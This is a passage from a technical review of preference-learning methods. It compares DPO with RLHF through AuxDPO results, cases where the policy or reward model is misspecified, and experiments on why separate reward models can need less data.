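The paper tested this example with 50 comparisons of response 1 with response 3 and 5 comparisons of each other pair. DPO reached an expected reward of 0.895. IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that encourages higher probabilities for preferred responses, both reached 0.969, still below the reference policy's expected reward of 1. AuxDPO reached 1.199. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO reached 1.17 and AuxDPO 1.20, so the offsets made little difference when the counts were balanced.

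These results match β = 1, for which the natural gradient step is −0.5, the value where AuxDPO stopped. The best θ for that β is about −1.0, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore approximates RLHF's solution, and the approximation gets worse as β falls.

| β | Natural gradient step | Best θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.053 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −20 |

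The large discrepancy at β = 0.1 does little harm here, because the model gives response 2 more than 99% of the time with either value of θ. But the paper's guarantee that AuxDPO comes close to RLHF's solution applies only when β is large enough, and developers often use β = 0.1 or less.

### AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B

The larger experiments used two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. The researchers trained each model either on the UltraFeedback comparisons or on 80% of the benchmark, with the rest held out for testing. For MMLU-Pro, they made each preference pair from the correct answer and a wrong one.

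The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Before training, it answered 25.4% correctly.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

A second measure was ranking accuracy, or how often the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. After training on UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 32.4% above the starting model's with AuxDPO, 19.9% with DPOP and 14.3% with DPO. After training on RewardBench 2 itself, the gains were 66.7%, 62.3% and 56.0%. AuxDPO did best on both measures and also beat DPO on two smaller models.

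It is less clear that AuxDPO did better for the reason the theory gives. The method is supposed to approach RLHF's solution, but the experiments include no RLHF model to compare it with. The MMLU-Pro labels always favour the correct answer, so they lack the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The ranking measure uses the policy's probabilities, which depend on the reference policy as well as the reward DPO learned.

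The method used on the large model also departs from the theory. The condition on the offsets involves an average over all possible responses, but the researchers could only estimate it from small batches. With billions of parameters and a few responses, the gradients of the log probabilities are usually linearly independent. Only offsets of zero then satisfy the estimated condition exactly, which would reduce AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. The researchers therefore replaced the condition with a penalty and added a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Offsets trained this way might help for a reason other than the one in the theory, for example by letting training ignore records that are hard to fit.

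An experiment on the number of trainable parameters gives the theory some support. If the policy's limits cause DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. The researchers report that it did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block of a network or a small adapter inside it. But AuxDPO also beat DPO by 12 percentage points on MMLU-Pro in the full fine-tuning run with UltraFeedback, where limited capacity is a less obvious explanation. AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

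### Limits on the policy, the reward model or both

RLHF has two model classes that can be too small, while DPO has one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses each combination, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Its main example has two good responses with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. A limited model must place the bad response's score halfway between those of the good ones. The table gives the regularised values for β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

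| What is limited | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither class | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy class only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward class only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Suppose there are two good responses and one bad one, and the policy class is limited so that the policy can favour either good response over the other, but the bad one's probability is always between theirs. Favouring one good response predicts its wins over the bad response better and the other good response's wins worse. Annotators are evenly split between the good responses, so DPO fits the preferences best by staying at the reference policy. RLHF learns the true reward first. Its second stage can then increase the expected reward by favouring one good response, which takes probability from the bad one. With β = 0.1, the RLHF policy gives one of the good responses almost all the time.

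This failure has a different cause from the reversal with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Here annotators compare every pair equally often, and the natural gradient step is zero, so AuxDPO's local approximation would also leave the policy unchanged. RLHF has an advantage only when β is below about a third and the best policy is far from the reference policy.

Online DPO does not always close the gap. The paper raises the good responses' rewards to 12, sets β = 1 and limits how strongly the policy can favour one of them. The best allowed policy has a regularised value of 9.93, but both offline DPO and online DPO with the PILAF sampler stay at the reference policy's value of 8. PILAF makes DPO follow the regularised value only when the implicit reward gaps are close to the true gaps, and this policy class cannot represent a gap anywhere near 12.

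When the reward class is limited instead, the same argument applies to the reward model. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the second stage of RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO doesn't use the reward model, and its unrestricted policy recovers the true reward gaps.

When neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the true reward, but both can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same reward and end at the same policy, as in the earlier equivalence results. Online DPO can do better because it fits the reward on the current policy's responses. In one example, with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, offline DPO and RLHF both reach a regularised value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3. The comparison is slightly unfair to RLHF, which could also collect new preference data and refit its reward model.

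If one class is larger than the other but both are too small, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one example from the paper, the reward model can express only a single reward, which wrongly ranks one good response above the other. RLHF still reaches 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because the wrong ranking happens to lower the bad response's probability. A reward that predicts annotators' choices less well can therefore lead to a better policy.

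### Experiments with GPT-2 Large

The researchers checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. A model trained to score harmlessness supplied the true reward. They compared online DPO with RLHF over three random seeds, using a squared loss on reward gaps in place of PPO for the second stage of RLHF. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

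- With the policy limited and the true reward available, RLHF did better.
- With a limited reward model and a fully trainable policy, DPO did better.
- With both limited, DPO did better, which the researchers attribute to a very weak reward model.
- With neither limited, RLHF gained a clear advantage when they multiplied the true reward by 4. This fits the earlier finding that online DPO follows the regularised value less closely when reward gaps are large.

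All four results agree with the theory, but the experiments varied the information each method received as well as the size of the model classes. Online DPO received preference rates computed from the true reward on new responses throughout training. RLHF received the true reward in the first and last comparisons and a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset in the other two. Online DPO won both runs with a limited reward model, where it had better information than RLHF. RLHF might also have lost with a large enough reward model trained on too little data.

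The paper also cites larger studies in support, including one by Xu and colleagues in which RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO. Another of its examples is less convincing. It attributes DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

### Whether a smaller β removes the error

Nika and colleagues' bounds favour DPO when no linear reward matches the true one, because a developer can shrink DPO's extra error, but not RLHF's, by reducing β as the dataset grows. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also favours DPO in this case, where the reward class is limited and the policy class is nearly adequate. The result does not carry over to a policy class that is too small, because a smaller β makes the DPO policy more strongly favour responses with higher fitted rewards, whether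 or not those rewards rank the responses correctly. In the one-parameter example, with five sixths of the comparisons between responses 1 and 3, DPO's expected reward is 1.06 below the best response's when β = 2. With β = 0.1, it is still 1.02 below, because the policy now gives response 1 about 98% of the time, while the best policy in the same class would almost always give response 2.

To choose between DPO and RLHF, a developer needs to know whether the reward model or the policy is misspecified. DPO avoids the errors of a misspecified reward model, but when the policy is misspecified, a good reward model allows RLHF to find the best policy available.

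### From three responses to a large model

The constructed examples prove that each failure is possible, but not that it is large or common. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that DPO can beat RLHF even when the reward class is the larger of the two, but the difference in regularised value in the proof's example is about 0.000005.

A network with eight billion parameters can represent only a tiny part of the space of conceivable rewards, because that space has far more dimensions than the network has parameters. The true reward could still be close to one that the network can represent. Most of the rewards it cannot represent would score texts more or less at random, whereas human preferences have a good deal of structure, and a pretrained network has features that capture some of it.

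The theorems also assume unlimited comparisons and too few parameters, but large models usually train under the opposite conditions. The version of UltraFeedback used for AuxDPO has about 340,000 pairs, far fewer than the number of parameters in Llama 3.1 8B. A model that large may be able to fit nearly every recorded pair without fitting others worse. If so, its errors are more likely to come from memorised labels or poor generalisation to responses that nobody compared.

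The theorems are more relevant when training can change behaviour in only a few directions. This can happen when a developer trains a small adapter, freezes most of the layers or stops early. It can also happen when a network represents different responses in similar ways, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never". The single parameter in the length example also prevents training from adjusting each response independently.

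A direct test on a large model would change only how often each pair appears in the data, keeping the responses and their preference rates fixed. If the DPO model's ranking changed and an RLHF model's did not, the pair frequencies would be the likely cause. Neither paper ran this test on a language model. Until someone does, the easiest precaution is to draw most pairs from the reference policy, which brings DPO's weights close to RLHF's, at least when β is large and the reward gaps are small.

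## Why a separate reward model can need less data

Two-stage training often produces a better model than DPO does from the same comparisons, even though a reward model fitted to those comparisons cannot add information about what annotators want.

This limit implies that no method that goes through a reward model can beat the best possible use of the raw comparisons. Such a method could still beat DPO, which may be far from the best possible use. A limited dataset leaves many reward gaps undetermined, and each method estimates them in its own way. It remains to explain why a reward model would estimate them better than a policy does.

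### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* measured the difference on summaries of forum posts. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on example summaries, then ran DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They also trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. In what they call an online round, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from a policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both approaches used the same loss, and no annotator judged the new summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones, averaged over three training runs.

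| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online round from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online round from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

At 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 49.7% after DPO to 59.3% after a further online round. This comparison slightly overstates the reward model's advantage, because the second model was trained for twice as many steps. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage is 6.4 points at the lower step count (56.1% against 49.7%) and 7.1 points at the higher one (59.3% against 52.2%). Each evaluation used 600 posts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

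### The value of a partial response

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* attributes the difference to how language models produce text. A reward model gives a finished response a single score, while a policy chooses tokens one at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect how good the finished response is likely to be.

Let q be the value of a response so far, including the latest token. The optimal policy gives each possible next token a probability proportional to

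π_ref(next token | text so far) × exp(q/β).

The values follow from working backwards from the end of the response:

- if the response is complete, q is its reward, r*;
- otherwise, q = β × the log of the average of exp(q′/β), where q′ is the value after one more token and the average is over tokens drawn from the reference policy.

This q is the potential that appeared earlier, when DPO's log ratios divided a reward among tokens. It depends on both the reward and which continuations are likely under the reference policy.

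Suppose every response has two tokens, an opening and an answer. Annotators care only about the answer, which has a reward of 2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reference policy produces each of the four possible openings with equal probability, but it gives the right answer much more often after some openings than after others. The table shows the optimal policy for β = 1.

| Opening | Chance of a right answer under the reference policy | Value q of the opening | Log ratio for the opening | Log ratio for a right answer |
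|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.91 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.43 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.49 | −0.73 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.06 | −1.17 | 1.94 |

The two log ratios in each row add up to 0.77, apart from rounding, because every right answer has the same reward. A reward model can express this reward with one non-zero weight, on whether the answer is right, and a weight of zero on every opening. The reward is sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero. The policy needs a different log ratio for each opening, so with 50,000 possible openings it might need 50,000 different values, while the reward model would still need one non-zero weight.

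If DPO learned the right probabilities for the answers but left those of the openings unchanged, its implicit rewards for right answers would be those in the last column. It would predict that annotators prefer a right answer after opening 4 to one after opening 1 in 86% of comparisons, when they would be evenly split. DPO has to learn from the annotators' choices to change the openings' probabilities so that they offset this difference. A reward model whose initial rewards don't depend on the opening needs no data to get this right.

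The policy in RLHF must eventually learn the same log ratios, but it can learn them from responses that the reward model scores. A developer can generate millions of these responses without collecting more human labels.

### When sparsity saves comparisons

The paper proves a version of this idea for two-token responses. The reward depends on the first token through d features, only k of which have non-zero weights, and on the second token through a single feature. That feature includes an amount that depends on all d features of the first token but is the same for every second token. A reward model adds the whole feature to its score. A policy normalises the probabilities of the second token separately for each first token, so the shared amount cancels. The policy's weights for the first token must therefore supply that amount, which makes all d of them non-zero.

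The theorem measures the mean squared error of the reward gaps over the compared pairs. Leaving out constants and minor terms, after n comparisons it is

- at most of order √(k log d / n) for the reward model;
- at least of order d/n for DPO.

The table evaluates both expressions for d = 10,000 and k = 10, with all constants set to 1.

| Comparisons | Reward model, at most | DPO, at least |
|---|---|---|
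| 10,000 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.001 |

The reward model has a clear advantage at 100,000 comparisons. Beyond about 1.1 million, the upper bound on its error is above the lower bound on DPO's, so the theorem no longer shows which method is more accurate. A companion result compares the two methods' shortfalls in regularised value, where RLHF's bound is only of order (k log d / n)^(1/4). If one also ignores factors for the geometry of the data, that separation ends at about 48,000 comparisons and so would not cover a dataset of 100,000.

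The advantage depends on how the developer fits the reward model. The theorem uses an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss and pushes unneeded weights to zero. Without this penalty, maximum likelihood has an error of order d/n, the same rate as DPO's lower bound. The theorem also assumes both methods are given the correct weights for the second token.

The lower bound for DPO takes the worst case over the dense part of its weights, as if the learner knew nothing about that part, although the features and the reference policy determine it in the construction. A DPO learner who worked it out could penalise departures from it instead of from zero, and a lemma in the same paper would then give DPO the reward model's rate. The theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its statement suggests, namely that fitting the policy loses the benefit of a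 sparse reward if the learner's only default is that weights should be small or zero. If the features describe whole responses, the reward and the policy have the same weights, so this difference in rates does not arise.

In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use this theory to motivate their own reward-model method, but they describe the theory's separations as deliberately stylised. Their method ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly on Pythia-410M, compared with 52.4% for DPO. They acknowledge that the two methods did not have equal information, because theirs uses an explicit reward model and DPO does not.

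*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tests this more directly, using GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each subset, once with labels for which response was better overall and once with labels for which was safer. Both models fitted at least 85% of their training pairs. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

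The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment didn't measure whether the reward was sparse, and anything else that makes implicit rewards harder to learn would produce the same pattern. The researchers also trained both models with the same settings, which may not suit both equally. In the summarisation experiments, DPO's learning rate was a tenth of the reward model's because a low rate worked much better for DPO.

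### Other explanations for the gap

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers five other reasons why the online round might help.

Training on the policy's own responses might help in itself. The paper argues, but does not test experimentally, that these responses bring no new information about preferences. Even if that is right, they show where the current policy makes mistakes, and the reward model may be accurate enough to correct them.

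Another experiment in the paper suggests that the source of the responses matters. The researchers replaced the human dataset, whose summaries came from many different models, with pairs sampled from the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. DPO then won 56.8% of comparisons and an online round starting from the supervised model won 58.8%, so online training's advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. A direct test would be to train a policy to match the reward model's score differences on the original responses. If that policy performed as well as online training, new responses would not be necessary.

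**Staying close to the reference policy.** Offline DPO controls the KL divergence poorly, but the penalty Song and colleagues added did not make it perform quite as well as online methods. In the summarisation experiments, the gap remained even though the same form of regularisation was used with and without the reward model.

**Easier optimisation.** Redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the answer. If this were the reason, more generated examples should help further. But nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

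**More varied data.** Developers often train reward models on broader collections of comparisons than they use for DPO. If reward models simply make better use of variety, their advantage should shrink when the data are narrow. The experiment with GPT-4o's labels also tested this, and an online round starting from the DPO model still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. The paper counts this as evidence against the explanation, but the smaller advantage when starting from the supervised model supports it. The reported results for this dataset also include no second pass of offline DPO for comparison.

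**Better generalisation.** Reward models may be more accurate on unfamiliar responses. The researchers did not rule this out. They compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a version of the implicit reward that uses only the policy's log probabilities, without the reference policy. The table gives the likelihood of held-out human choices under each, where guessing would give 0.5.

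| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Log probabilities only | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The researchers also used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 sampled summaries. With enough samples, the three methods ranked in the same order as in the table.

The reward model did best even on held-out comparisons of the same kind as its training data, so unfamiliar responses cannot be the whole reason for its advantage. At both sizes, removing the reference policy eliminates more than half of the difference between DPO and the reward model, so the need to build a score from token probabilities can account only for the rest. However, β and the learning rate also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy. A low likelihood may also mean that the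 implicit reward gaps are too small rather than in the wrong direction, but the test with sampled summaries avoids this problem because it depends only on how the summaries are ranked.

### Judging may be simpler than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than producing a good one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it. If annotators follow a simple rule, a reward model may learn that rule from fewer comparisons than a policy needs to learn to satisfy it.

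A network that can represent a policy can usually represent just as many rewards, so neither method has the advantage of fewer candidates to search. The explanation therefore also assumes that neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions first. Under this assumption, the reward model learns a simple reward, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The paper proves that RLHF restricted to a set of simple rewards gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to the policies optimal for those rewards, if the policy class contains those policies. Offline DPO instead searches the whole policy class.

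This agrees with the account based on partial responses. Apart from normalisation, a language model's scores for the next token are the values of the possible continuations. Computing those values from a reward requires planning over everything that might follow, while an implicit reward can be computed from a policy with only logarithms, so a one-to-one match between rewards and policies doesn't make them equally easy to learn.

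As evidence that judging summaries is simple, the paper reports that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A reward model much larger than the policy brought no visible improvement. However, larger reward models could also fail to do better because there were too few comparisons, even if the true reward were complicated.

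A stronger test is to remove the difference in difficulty and see whether the gap disappears. The researchers did this in two ways.

- **Two-word summaries.** Very short responses require little planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and also judged the results. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons with GPT-4o's own two-word summaries, and an online round raised this only to 23.2%.
- **ROUGE-L.** This metric scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in order, in a hidden reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. DPO scored 0.354, an online round gave 0.352, and a second pass of DPO gave 0.358.

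Both results fit the prediction, but neither isolates the cause. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model couldn't see the reference summary and may have been inaccurate. A poor reward model would make the online round useless whatever the explanation for the gap. The experiment with short summaries changed the data, the annotator and the standard of comparison as well as the length. Short responses also don't guarantee a small gap. In the theorem about sparse rewards, the gap is large even though responses have only two tokens, and it depends on how complicated the values of the first tokens are.

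It would count against the hypothesis if an accurate reward model still needed fewer comparisons than DPO on a task where judging is as hard as generating, or if DPO needed just as few on a task where judging is much easier. The hypothesis also predicts a larger gap on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work by AI agents, which these experiments didn't test.

### A case where generating is hard and DPO does well

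In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a task of the second kind, finding Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes, only one of which was a valid cycle. The implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, and a separate reward model did so in 98.0%. The policy that defines the implicit reward never produced a valid route.

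They also prove that an implicit reward can separate right from wrong responses without the policy becoming good at the task. An implicit reward that puts every correct response δ above every incorrect one need not raise the probability of a correct response by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a valid route once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still find one only about once in 45 million.

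The recursion for partial responses helps explain this. When the reference policy almost never succeeds, nearly every unfinished route has a value close to zero, so the policy has little to learn until the route is almost complete. Partial responses have complicated values when the reference policy succeeds fairly often and its chances depend on how it begins, as in the example with four openings. How hard it is to generate a good response is therefore a poor guide to how hard the implicit reward is to learn. The experiment refutes the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a policy must learn to generate good responses before its implicit reward can judge them. It doesn't refute the claim that a separate reward model can need less data, because it compares final accuracy rather than the number of comparisons each method needs.

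### Generalising from meaning or from wording

Razin and colleagues propose a different reason why implicit rewards often do worse, which is that they depend more on the particular tokens in a response. Consider a reward model whose network is fixed except for the weights in its last layer. A training step on one pair changes the score of any other response y in proportion to

φ(x, y) · (φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)),

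where φ is again the network's list of features. If two responses have similar features, their scores change together, even if they have no words in common.

An implicit reward is less reliable in this respect. Suppose that annotators prefer the one-word answer "big" to "tiny". If the network gives "large" features similar to those of "big", a reward model's score for "large" rises too. In a policy with a separate score for each word, training leaves the score for "large" unchanged, and the probability of "large" falls slightly as that of "big" rises. Real language models share parameters between words, so the effect varies, but Razin and colleagues show that raising the implicit reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning. They also construct cases where an implicit reward provably fails on words absent from the training data, while a reward model with well-organised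 features succeeds.

To test this, they trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, the separate reward models were more accurate in most cases. When they changed the subject to mathematics or programming, the implicit rewards did as well or better. If the reward models did better only because they had found a simpler and more general rule, they would probably have kept their advantage on new subjects.

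Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a broader disadvantage in an earlier study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time, then tested them on new comparisons from that dataset and from others. On the training dataset, implicit rewards and separate reward models were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. The similar accuracy on the training dataset disagrees with the results in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and with those of Razin and colleagues, who found that implicit rewards often did worse there too.

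These differences can affect the final policy. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then ran two further rounds, using a reward to label the model's new responses. The DPO model scored 10.1 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. The further rounds raised the score to 13.9 with labels from a separate reward model, but only to 11.1 with labels from DPO's implicit reward. Both rewards were learned from the same UltraFeedback comparisons.

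Work from 2026 reports similar results. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that repeated rounds of DPO beat offline DPO, and that a separate preference model judges newly generated responses more accurately than the implicit one. Zeng and colleagues also report lower win rates for DPO than for RLHF and attribute this to the reward model's ability to generalise. Neither finding distinguishes between the explanations, because sparse rewards, simpler judging and less dependence on wording would all favour the separate model.

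### Choosing between them on a new task

DPO has matched or beaten reward-model methods in several of these tests, including the ROUGE-L task, the Hamiltonian cycles and the changes of subject. It can also do better when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward. A developer therefore can't assume that a separate reward model will reduce the number of comparisons needed on a new task.

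A developer can test whether a separate reward model does better at fairly low cost, by training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons, sampling new pairs of responses from the policy, and asking annotators to judge them. If the reward model and the policy's implicit reward each predict about 70% of the choices correctly, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes at most about 2,000 judgements, and usually fewer because both are tested on the same pairs. The prompts should be of the kinds the model will face in use, since a reward model that does better on paraphrases may do worse on a new subject.
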